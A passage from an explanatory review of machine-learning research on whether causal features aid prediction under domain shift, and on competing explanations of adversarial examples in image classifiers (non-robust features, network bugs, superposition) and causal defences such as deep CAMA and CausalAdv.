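Since a causal mechanism should be the same in both domains, Machlanski and colleagues infer that some features were not causes or that there were unmeasured confounders. But a plot that treats features one at a time could also show a shift for a genuine cause because another cause had changed. For example, if Y := X₁ + X₂ and the average of X₂ rises, then Y is higher at every value of X₁, even though the mechanism is unchanged.

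They also simulated data in which a causal predictor does win:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of features they call non-causal, a and b are fixed, and the noise has variance 1. In the training data s = 1. The model with all features is more accurate if s is still 1 in the test data, but the model that uses only x is more accurate if s changes to −1.

To calculate the size of the effect, let v be the variance of b·r, and suppose that r has mean zero and is independent of x. With plenty of data, the model with all features learns ax + b·r. Its expected squared error is 1 when s = 1 and 1 + 4v when s = −1, because the b·r term then has the wrong sign. The model with only x has an expected squared error of 1 + v in both cases.

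This shows that unstable features can do harm, but not that causes are the stable features. If the equation is the assignment that produces y, then r is a direct cause of y just as x is, and changing s alters the mechanism of y, which the theory assumes stays fixed. Swapping the labels "causal" and "non-causal" would reverse the conclusion without changing the arithmetic.

Machlanski and colleagues also criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking whether features were stable before counting them as causal. That check would have tested the theory better. But in practice it requires data from more than one domain, and anyone with those data can select stable features without asking which are causes.

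### Hidden causes

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that extra features help because real datasets usually have a hidden confounder of the features and the target, and its distribution differs between domains. This changes the relationship between the measured causes and the target, so there may be no stable relationship to learn from those causes alone.

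In the earlier example of shorts and ice cream, the hidden confounder is the weather. Suppose the records also include sunglasses sales. These sales neither cause ice cream purchases nor result from them, but they indicate how sunny it is, so they improve predictions in both the sunny town and the cloudier one. A rule that allows only direct causes as inputs would exclude them.

In slides about this work, Reddy and colleagues report accuracy in new domains for several training methods. Boosted decision trees reached 69.9 percent with causal features, 76.7 percent with arguably causal features and 77.0 percent with all features. A simple neural network did slightly better with arguably causal features than with all features, at 73.8 against 73.3 percent. Leaving out non-causes thus made little difference, but leaving out possible causes as well lowered accuracy considerably.

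### How large the shift has to be

A small model from Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, brings these points together. The target Y has two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two effects, X₃ and X₄:

Y := X₁ + X₂ + noise, X₃ := Y + noise, X₄ := Y + noise

X₁ and X₂ are independent, and both have variance 1, as do all the noise terms. In the new domain, a shift adds t to each of X₁, X₂ and X₃, in addition to any change in X₃ caused by Y. The mechanism of X₄ stays the same. The table shows the expected squared error of linear models trained in the old domain. The formula in the first row follows from the equations, and Kostin and colleagues give the other three.

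| Features used | Error after a shift of t | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cause (X₁) | 2 + t² | 2.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 |
| Both causes (X₁, X₂) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and the stable effect (X₁, X₂, X₄) | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

As the theory predicts, no shift affects the error of the model with both causes. But the model with all four features is more accurate until t exceeds √6, about 2.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. Nastl and Hardt's results are what one would expect if the shifts in their datasets were below a similar threshold.

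Adding X₄ to the causal model halves its error at every value of t. X₄ is an effect of Y, so a predictor that uses only the causes of Y would leave it out, but its relationship to Y is as stable as the mechanism that produces Y.

The model in the top row has correctly learned the effect of X₁, a genuine cause of Y. Its error still grows faster than any other model's because it omits another cause, X₂, which has also shifted. Nastl and Hardt's cautious selections probably left out many real causes, so they may resemble this row more than the one below it. A model can therefore fail badly in a new setting without relying on spurious features, and one that relies partly on effects of Y can do well there.

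### Choosing a model with a few new examples

In practice nobody knows t in advance. Kostin and colleagues ask whether causal knowledge helps someone who has plenty of data from the old domain and a few labelled examples from the new one. They train a linear model on each plausible set of features using the old data, then use the new examples to choose among the models.

The number of new examples needed depends on the margin Δ, the difference in error between the best candidate and its rival. They prove that no algorithm can reliably exploit the better of two candidates with far fewer than 1/Δ new examples. Their own procedure can do so with somewhat more than 1/Δ, provided that the best candidate is accurate enough and there are also enough examples for the number of features.

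Large shifts make the choice easier. In the model above, the three stable features beat all four by 0.83 when t = 3. When t = 1.2, all four are better by less than 0.01, so telling the candidates apart takes over a hundred times as many examples, though a wrong choice then matters little. Medium shifts are the difficult cases. In simulations with only four new examples, the procedure did worse at medium shifts than the model with the three stable features, and it got worse as the number of candidates grew. Knowing the causal graph helps here because it reduces the number of candidates. With eight examples the problem was much smaller, and at large shifts the procedure found the stable features even when every subset was a candidate.

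Real data may not narrow down which sets of features to consider. Kostin and colleagues also tried to predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others. Tests for stable relationships across several experiments rejected every set of features, which they attribute to the many unobserved variables in the system. They had to use all 512 subsets of the nine genes, which requires no causal knowledge.

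Causal information can also guide the construction of new features, instead of determining which existing ones to keep. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal graph to build new features from existing ones. When the researchers shifted the inputs in ways that preserved the mechanisms, as the theory assumes, the system's performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest systems guided by correlation. They also tested it on census survey data, where the mechanisms were not guaranteed to stay the same, and it kept 91 to 95 percent of its original performance across three changes of state or year. In two of these three shifts, one of the correlation-based systems did worse than the unprocessed features. These results are compatible with Nastl and Hardt's, because using a causal graph to build extra features does not require discarding informative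 features that are not causes.

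## Where adversarial examples come from

An adversarial example is designed to fool a particular network, unlike a blurred photograph or data from a new hospital, and such attacks usually succeed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image network that labelled 95 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly. After an attack that changed pixel values by an average of 1 percent of their range or less, the network labelled none correctly.

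Researchers disagree about what the attacker exploits. It could be patterns in the images that predict the label but that people don't notice. It could be defects in the individual network that don't correspond to anything in the data. Or vulnerability could be a side effect of storing many features in a layer with few dimensions. Each explanation implies something different about what the network has learned.

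### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For a task with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, they distinguish three kinds:

- A feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, so that E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.
- A useful feature is robust if it stays correlated with the label after the worst change δ that the attacker is allowed to make, so that E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.
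- A useful feature is non-robust if this second condition fails for every γ ≥ 0. An attacker can then destroy or reverse its link to the label.

Ordinary training doesn't favour robust features over non-robust ones, because the loss depends only on how well the features predict the label.

### A hundred weak features

An example shows why the most accurate rule can also be the easiest to attack. Let y be 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in 90 percent of cases and −y in the rest. Each of a hundred weak features equals 0.3y plus its own independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

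A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 62 percent of the time. But averaging all hundred features shrinks the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1, while the signal stays at 0.3. The average has the wrong sign only when the noise is more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it gives the right label 99.9 percent of the time.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.6 can move each weak feature by 0.6 against the label. This changes the mean of their average from 0.3y to −0.3y, and accuracy falls to 0.1 percent. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.4, or from −1 to −0.4, and keeps its sign.

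| Rule | No change | Shifts of 0.6 in random directions | Shifts of 0.6 against the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Sign of the average of the weak features | 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.1% |

Random shifts do little harm because they mostly cancel out. The attack reduces the strong feature's usefulness from 0.8 to 0.2, and the usefulness of the average, scaled to variance 1, from 0.95 to −0.95.

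A network trained on all 101 features would rely mainly on the weak ones, because together they typically supply about eight times as much evidence (in log-odds) as the strong one. Everything it learned would be true, and the label could even cause every weak feature through a mechanism that never changes. The attack works by overwriting the features after that mechanism has produced them.

### Adversarial training

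The standard defence is *adversarial training*, which replaces the usual loss with the worst loss an attacker can cause. The network's parameters are chosen to minimize

E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)]

In adversarial training, an attack first changes each batch of images to increase the current network's loss, and the network then learns from the changed images with their original labels. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss fastest. If a step exceeds the limit on the size of the change, PGD moves back within it.

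In the example, adversarial training would make the network rely on the strong feature. It would then be right 90 percent of the time with or without an attack, but would lose almost ten points of ordinary accuracy. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, the vulnerability is structural, because the most accurate predictor has to use the weak features. Vulnerability is not always structural. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a task in which some rule is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but standard training finds a rule that is accurate and not robust.

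### Images without non-robust features

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

They first trained a network adversarially, assuming it would use mostly robust features. For each training image x, they then picked a different training image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the network's second-to-last layer. They gave the adjusted image x's label. The adjusted image therefore matched x in the features that the robust network used, while its other features came from a random image and should not have predicted the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

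The table gives the accuracy of new networks on the original test images. The attack limits are Euclidean lengths, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, on "robustified" images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
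| Standard, on control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5 to 48.2 percent, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data. But the new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment, limiting how much an attack could change each pixel value. With a limit of 3/255, the network trained on robustified images was 42.2 percent accurate under attack, compared with 83.2 percent for an adversarially trained network. At 8/255, the accuracies were 2.0 and 61.6 percent. Most successful attacks on the first network still changed features that other copies of it also used. The researchers attribute this to the network building new non-robust features out of the robustified images. If so, the features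 a network learns depend on how it processes the dataset as well as on the dataset itself.

### Learning from mislabelled images

A second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tests whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. They took each training image, chose a target class, and used an attack to find a small change that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class. They then labelled the changed image with the target class. The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person.

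The target class was random in one version and always the next class in the list in the other, so in the second version every image labelled "cat" showed a bird. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The ImageNet column refers to a subset of photographs sorted into nine groups of animals.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
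|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10 percent on either dataset. The "next class" result is more surprising, because a network could have fitted those training images by learning that bird shapes mean "cat", and it would then get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. The network did learn this to some extent, since 16.2 percent of its answers on ordinary photographs matched the shifted labels, but far more matched the correct labels.

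The same thing happens when we shift the hundred weak features to point to the opposite label, leave the strong feature unchanged, and store each case with the opposite label. The best rule for this dataset treats the strong feature as evidence against the label it normally indicates, but it would still label 99.6 percent of ordinary cases correctly because the weak features together outweigh the strong one.

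A new network starts from random parameters and can't inherit the defects of the network under attack. If it learns to recognise ordinary cats from changes that pushed birds towards "cat", those changes must share something with ordinary photographs of cats. This is the best evidence that some attacks use real patterns in the data. In the random version, though, part of the score may come from faint traces of robust features. When Ilyas and colleagues made the changes with an adversarially trained network instead, a new network still scored 25.2 percent in the random version, but only 5.8 percent in the "next class" version.

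The patterns could also explain why adversarial examples transfer, meaning that a change designed for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features. This fits the results from five architectures, where the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled those that learned best from the relabelled images.

On this account, a vulnerable network has learned statistical patterns in the images that people don't use. These patterns need not be causal, since a pattern can predict the label "cat" either because cats produce it or because of how people photographed cats and stored the files.

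### Changes that teach nothing

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that other adversarial examples carry no such information. He trained ten additional networks with the same architecture as the target but different starting parameters. He then searched for changes to the input that made the target network choose the wrong class while the other ten still chose the right one.

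These changes fooled the target network 98.6 percent of the time but newly trained networks only 0.8 percent of the time. The figures for ordinary PGD were 99.6 and 52.1 percent. When Nakkiran repeated the "next class" experiment with the new changes, the resulting network labelled 2.5 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7 percent for PGD in the same set-up. It had learned to label birds "cat", and 75.9 percent of its answers matched the shifted labels.

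Nakkiran also built a task in which vulnerability can't come from the data. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on brightness withstands very large changes to the images. But when a network was trained on 10,000 of them until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a tiny perturbation changed its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

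In this case the network had learned the right feature early. Further training kept that feature and only bent the boundary between the classes around individual mislabelled images. An attack that exploits such a defect therefore reveals very little about which features a network has learned.

Nakkiran also objects to the definition of non-robust features. For any robust feature, one can construct a second function that agrees with it on every real image but reverses after a tiny change to the image. This function counts as useful and non-robust, so every dataset contains non-robust features under the definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition includes such artificial features, but point out that a network could not learn to classify ordinary photographs from them. Their argument therefore depends more on the relabelling experiment than on the definition.

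In their response to Nakkiran, Ilyas et al. say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their thesis requires only that some do, because networks would then remain vulnerable even if every defect were fixed. They add that their explanation of transfer is consistent with perturbations that do not transfer between networks and from which a newly trained network learns nothing useful.

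### How often each kind occurs

Both sides had shown that their kind of adversarial example exists, but not how common each kind is. Crawford and colleagues estimated this by training four extra copies of a network with different random seeds. They then measured how much each successful attack on the original network shifted the copies' average output, relative to the usual difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the copies also responded as if the class had changed, while a score near 0 means that the attack exploited something peculiar to the original network, which they call an adversarial bug.

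The answer depended on how much the attack could change each pixel value. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, 51 percent of successful attacks scored below 0.05 when the limit was 1/255, but only 0.1 percent did when it was 8/255. Exploiting a bug seems to take a smaller change than reversing a feature, but PGD mostly reverses features once the limit is large enough.

Sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for parameters at which the loss stays low even if they change slightly, reduced the bugs and left the features as they were. It cut the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255 from 51 to 9 percent. The average change needed to alter features shared with the copies stayed at 0.013 on the scale from 0 to 1, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. This is good evidence that the two weaknesses are at least partly separate.

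The scores may overstate the role of the data because they count whatever affects all the copies as a feature of the images. Copies with the same architecture and training procedure could also share defects. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds probably lie on a spectrum.

### Features that help only one kind of training

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features help training methods that don't use class labels, as one might expect if these features are real properties of images. The methods were contrastive learning, in which a network matches altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden parts; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Non-robust features were of little use under these methods, while robust and natural features transferred well between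 them. They conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

This finding doesn't contradict the relabelling experiment, in which networks did classify ordinary photographs, because a pattern can help to separate ten classes without helping much to fill in a missing patch. But the result makes it less likely that non-robust features correspond to latent factors such as an object's size or pose, which should be useful for many tasks. Networks trained without labels on robust features were also still easy to attack, which agrees with the later finding that training on robustified images does not guarantee a robust network.

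### Interference between features

The third explanation concerns how a network stores features. Suppose each feature has its own direction in a layer, so the layer's activations are

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is a direction of length 1. A later layer can read feature j by projecting h onto v_j, which gives

v_j · h = a_j + (sum over all other i) aᵢ (vᵢ · v_j)

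This sum is called interference. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but a layer with d dimensions can have at most d perpendicular directions. If a network stores more features than that, which is called superposition, some directions must overlap. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs as long as few features are present at once.

Suppose a layer with 100 dimensions stores 101 features. A hundred of them have an axis each, and the extra one points along the diagonal, (0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1), so it overlaps with each of the others by 0.1. When one of the hundred is present at strength 1, the reading for the extra feature is only 0.1, which is low enough for the network to ignore.

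An attacker who raises each of the hundred features by 0.1 raises that reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The activations are then exactly those the extra feature would have produced at full strength, so every later layer computes the same output in both cases. If the attacker instead raised or lowered each feature by 0.1 at random, the reading would typically change by only 0.1.

The arithmetic is similar to that of the hundred weak features, but here the hundred features need not be statistically related to the extra one. They matter only because they share a layer with it. On this account, a network may represent the right factors, and more of them than a robust network does. A linear probe for the extra feature could be accurate on ordinary inputs and still give a full-strength reading during the attack.

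### Evidence from toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes adversarial examples, using small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These networks use more superposition when each feature appears less often, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features appeared in the data. Attacks caused more reconstruction error in networks with more superposition, apart from one dip where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

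The amount of superposition only partly explained how robust a network was. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than other networks with the same amount, perhaps because of how their features were arranged.

These networks only copy their inputs. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy classification task instead. Each input number is evidence for one of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network must pass the input through a layer with m dimensions. The researchers could recompute the correct class after any change to the input, which let them count only the attacks that left it the same.

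When m = k, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When m = 2, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 percent for two classes to 11.1 percent for eight. Whether attacks transferred between networks also depended on how the features were arranged. When correlations in the inputs forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98 percent of attacks transferred, compared with 5 percent when the inputs were uncorrelated.

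Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Stevinson and colleagues derive the best direction for an attack from the overlaps between features, and report that PGD's changes match it closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. But the network is linear, so this direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores. PGD follows gradients, so it would find this direction whether or not the features overlapped.

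The toy models show that superposition can be enough to make a network vulnerable, but Stevinson and colleagues say they have not shown that it is necessary.

### Evidence from image classifiers

The evidence from real networks is much less direct, because researchers don't know the full list of features or how to vary superposition on its own. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, an image network, that were adversarially trained at different strengths. They estimated superposition indirectly, from the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. The error was lower for more robust networks. They conclude that robustness reduces superposition, and say they can think of no other explanation for the lower error.

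Alternatively, adversarial training may cause a network to drop non-robust features, which would leave simpler activations that are easier to reconstruct. Superposition might then fall because the features were dropped, even if it had not caused the original vulnerability. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it changes robustness and observes superposition. Testing whether superposition causes vulnerability requires changing superposition and measuring robustness.

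Stevinson and colleagues came closer to this with a vision transformer, an image network built on attention. They passed its final activations through a narrow layer before it scored the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Narrower layers make the directions for different classes overlap more. The table gives the average overlap, the accuracy with and without an attack that changes each pixel value by up to 2/255, and how well the overlaps predicted the attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target.

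| Width of the layer | Average overlap | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Correlation with predicted side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

The overlaps help predict how an attack affects the other classes when the layer is narrow, but they don't seem to determine whether the attack succeeds. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 removed most of the overlap, but accuracy against the attack barely rose. Under attack, the narrowest network lost 80 percent of its correct answers and the widest lost 85 percent.

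Accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose with the width of the layer, but accuracy under attack did not. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a sign of low capacity. It is also evidence against overlap in the last layer being the main cause of vulnerability in these networks. Interference in earlier layers could still be responsible, because the experiment did not vary it.

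### Are neurons too tidy for superposition?

Much of the case for superposition in real networks came from neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread this evidence. The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

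Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share of interpretable neurons to between 99 and 100 percent, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata therefore attributes the confusing neurons to flaws in the architecture rather than to superposition.

Research on language models points in a similar direction. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, call neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. One co-author, Lewis, had proposed superposition as an explanation of adversarial examples the year before. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed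 two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

These findings weaken the superposition account by removing some of the evidence that real networks pack unrelated features together. They don't refute it, because they mostly describe ordinary inputs, where the account also predicts little interference. For example, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes the sparsity test, in which researchers keep only the most strongly active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. In one model, keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. The weak activations therefore hardly matter on ordinary text, but an attack through interference would work by making many of them add up.

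Neurons with clear roles can also have overlapping effects. Stevinson and colleagues note that ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions. The directions for the classes therefore can't all be perpendicular, even if each neuron has a clear role. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a model's answer about a fact usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these neurons represent related concepts.

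Researchers also disagree about how far the new findings extend. In tests of 23 open models, inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models.

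A more direct test would be to attack both InceptionV1 and the improved versions that have interpretable neurons. If packing unrelated features into the same neurons is a main cause of vulnerability, the improved versions should be much harder to fool than InceptionV1 when both are equally accurate on unaltered images.

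## Causal explanations of adversarial vulnerability

Weak patterns in the data, defects in individual networks and overlapping features can all make a network vulnerable to adversarial attack, whatever it has learned about causes. Several research groups argue instead that networks are vulnerable because they learned correlations rather than causes, and have built defences based on this idea.

### Why a true mechanism might resist attack

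Schölkopf and colleagues begin with tasks in which the input causes the label, as when a person names finished images. Their argument has three steps:

1. The person's way of naming images is a mechanism of its own, separate from whatever produced the images.
2. A mechanism in a structural causal model holds, by definition, under every intervention the model allows. If changing pixels is an allowed intervention, the person goes on naming images in the same way afterwards.
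3. A network that approximates this mechanism should therefore also keep working, so adversarial examples should be harder to find.

The last step is weak because the person can name any image, but training constrains the network only on images like those in the dataset. An attacker searches just outside that set, and two functions can agree on every ordinary photograph yet disagree once a few pixels change. Schölkopf and colleagues concede in a footnote that attacks may exploit a poor approximation of the mechanism. A perfect copy of the person's judgement would resist attack regardless of how someone had obtained it.

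Ordinary classifiers also pose a problem for this argument. Many large photograph collections already have labels of this kind, because annotators chose them by looking at existing photographs, yet attacks on networks trained on those labels usually succeed.

For tasks in which the class causes the image, Schölkopf and colleagues point to a different defence, called analysis by synthesis. It models how each class generates images and then applies Bayes' rule:

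p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y) / p(x)

They cite the success of this defence as support for their view. But the defence works by modelling how images arise, so its success doesn't show that networks resist attack when they predict effects from causes. The defence also assumes that its model of how classes produce images still applies to the image under attack. An attacker who edits a photograph of a cat overrides that process by changing the image without changing the cat.

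In the earlier example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, an attacker who shifts only the weak features by 0.6 against the label cuts the classifier's accuracy from 99.9 to 0.4 percent. This happens even if the label causes every feature and the classifier models that process exactly, because the modeled process does not include the attack.

Now suppose the classifier also allows for an unknown shift, common to all the weak features, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A high average could then come from either the label or a shift, so the classifier relies on the strong feature and is right 90 percent of the time, with or without the attack. This protection depends on knowing what the attacker can change, and it lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs by ten percentage points.

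### Treating the perturbation as a hidden cause

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, add a variable of this kind to an image model called deep CAMA. In their causal graph, an image X has three causes:

- Y is the class, such as which digit someone wrote.
- M stands for whatever a person could manipulate, such as the digit's position.
- Z stands for all other causes, such as handwriting style.

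A valid perturbation is an intervention on M that leaves Y and Z unchanged. The model factorises accordingly:

p(x, y, z, m) = p(y) p(z) p(m) p(x | y, z, m)

Neural networks compute the last factor. When the training images are unaltered, training fixes m at 0 and adjusts the networks to make those images likely. To classify a new image, an inference network first estimates m from the image. For each possible class, another network then proposes several values of z. The model calculates how well each class explains the image given these values and uses Bayes' rule to convert the results into class probabilities.

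The model can also use unlabeled, manipulated test images to adapt to a new manipulation. It updates only the parts connected to M and keeps the parts that link class and style to the image fixed, since an intervention on M should not affect them.

Without this adaptation, deep CAMA was only slightly more accurate than an ordinary network when Zhang, Zhang and Li tested both on vertically shifted handwritten digits. Adapting it with 1 percent of the shifted images was enough to give it a clear advantage. Adapting to horizontal shifts did not make deep CAMA worse on vertical ones, whereas an ordinary network trained on one kind of shift sometimes got worse on the other. Zhang, Zhang and Li write that they do not claim generative models are superior on unseen manipulations without the adaptation.

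Deep CAMA was much more accurate than an ordinary network on adversarial digits, and adaptation added another 20 to 40 percentage points. But the model adapted using all the attacked test images. A harder test would let the attacker create new attacks against the adapted model.

Natural photographs were harder to classify. Generative classifiers of this type label fewer than half of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the researchers used only two of the ten classes, aeroplanes and frogs. Deep CAMA labelled 88.9 percent of the unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.6 percent for an ordinary convolutional network. It withstood attacks better than that network, though a strong enough attack defeated the adaptation too.

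One experiment tests whether the causal graph matters. Using synthetic data with a known graph, the researchers gave the model a wrong one, swapping some effects of the target with other causes of those effects. Swapping one pair did little harm, but robustness fell considerably as they swapped more. A correct graph therefore helped, but the researchers had supplied it, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can learn causal structure from observational data.

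### Content, style and CausalAdv

*CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) uses a different graph, also built from human knowledge. In this graph, content C and style S are independent and together cause the image X, while content alone causes the label Y. A perturbation E depends on the image, the label and the parameters of the network under attack, and adding E to X gives the altered image. Setting E to zero produces ordinary data, while an attack replaces the mechanism that determines E.

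Once the image is known, style and label become correlated. Zhang, Gong and colleagues call this correlation spurious and conclude that networks are vulnerable because they rely on it. In their account, a network could discard the content and still predict well from this correlation.

Their own graph contradicts this. If style is independent of content, and only content causes the label, then style carries information about the label only in combination with the image. Suppose the brightness of a patch is the object's own shade plus the strength of the lighting. The lighting alone gives no information about the object's shade, but subtracting it from the brightness gives that shade. A network that uses lighting in this way is using it correctly. Grass, by contrast, predicts cows because the two occur together in pictures, and the graph rules out that kind of dependence. Zhang, Gong and colleagues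 also cite the experiment in which networks learned from images that looked mislabelled, but those networks used features that predict the label on their own.

The training objective is meant to give attacked and ordinary images the same relationship between image and label, and the same relationship between image, style and label. In practice, it combines four prediction errors. Two come from the main classifier, on attacked and on ordinary images, and two from a second classifier that predicts the label from an estimate of style. This estimate comes from the part of the network's activations that the main classifier ignores, and random noise stands in for the range of possible styles. Nothing in the procedure ties the estimate to lighting, texture or any other property of the scene.

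If the objective included only the main classifier's error on attacked images, it would be ordinary adversarial training. A second version of CausalAdv builds in the same way on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for ordinary and attacked images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The researchers ran AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks, on a larger network than the one used for the other columns.

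| Training | Unaltered images | PGD attack | AutoAttack, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.6% | 51.9% | 49.6% |
| CausalAdv, standard version | 80.4% | 54.4% | 51.6% |
| TRADES | 81.4% | 53.6% | 52.5% |
| CausalAdv, TRADES version | 81.2% | 54.6% | 54.1% |

Nearly all of the robustness comes from adversarial training, and the style terms add about two points against AutoAttack. Another variant of adversarial training, for which the researchers describe no causal graph, reached 53.7 percent.

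The PGD column gives each network's accuracy at its best point during training. By the end of training, the standard network had fallen to 46.4 percent and CausalAdv only to 51.8 percent. So part of the benefit is that CausalAdv overfits less to the attacks used in training, and many kinds of added penalty might also reduce that overfitting.

### Does separating causes go with robustness?

If these methods work because they separate causes from everything else, networks that separate them better should be more robust. In *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023) tested this on deep CAMA, CausalAdv and two other networks, CaaM and DICE. Each has one internal signal meant to carry the causes of the label and another meant for the rest, such as background and lighting.

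They measured separation with distance correlation, which compares how far apart pairs of images are in one signal with how far apart the same pairs are in the other. It is 0 only if the signals are independent, and the separation score is 1 minus this value. They also trained decoders to reconstruct the image from each signal, to see how much detail each contained. They measured robustness as the drop from accuracy on unaltered images to average accuracy across seven attack settings.

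Across four networks and three datasets, separation correlated with the drop in accuracy under attack at −0.82 (p = 0.001). Ness and colleagues call this strong evidence that causally disentangled representations help, but add that four architectures and three simple datasets are too few for definite conclusions. The CIFAR-10 results show some of the difficulties.

| Network | Adversarial training | Separation | Unaltered images | Under attack | Drop in points |
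|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CAMA | no | 0.93 | 35.1% | 23.3% | 11.8 |
| CausalAdv | yes | 0.85 | 80.5% | 45.4% | 35.1 |
| DICE | yes | 0.33 | 79.3% | 39.7% | 39.6 |
| CaaM | no | 0.06 | 83.6% | 4.5% | 79.1 |

Deep CAMA had the smallest drop in accuracy partly because its accuracy was already low before the attack. It was also the only network that didn't share the common architecture, and the researchers tested it without its adaptation step. Separation did not correlate significantly with accuracy under attack itself (0.43).

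The correlation depends heavily on CaaM, which was designed to recognise objects in unusual surroundings and receives no adversarial training. Without CaaM, the correlation recalculated from the published figures is −0.48, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with nine data points.

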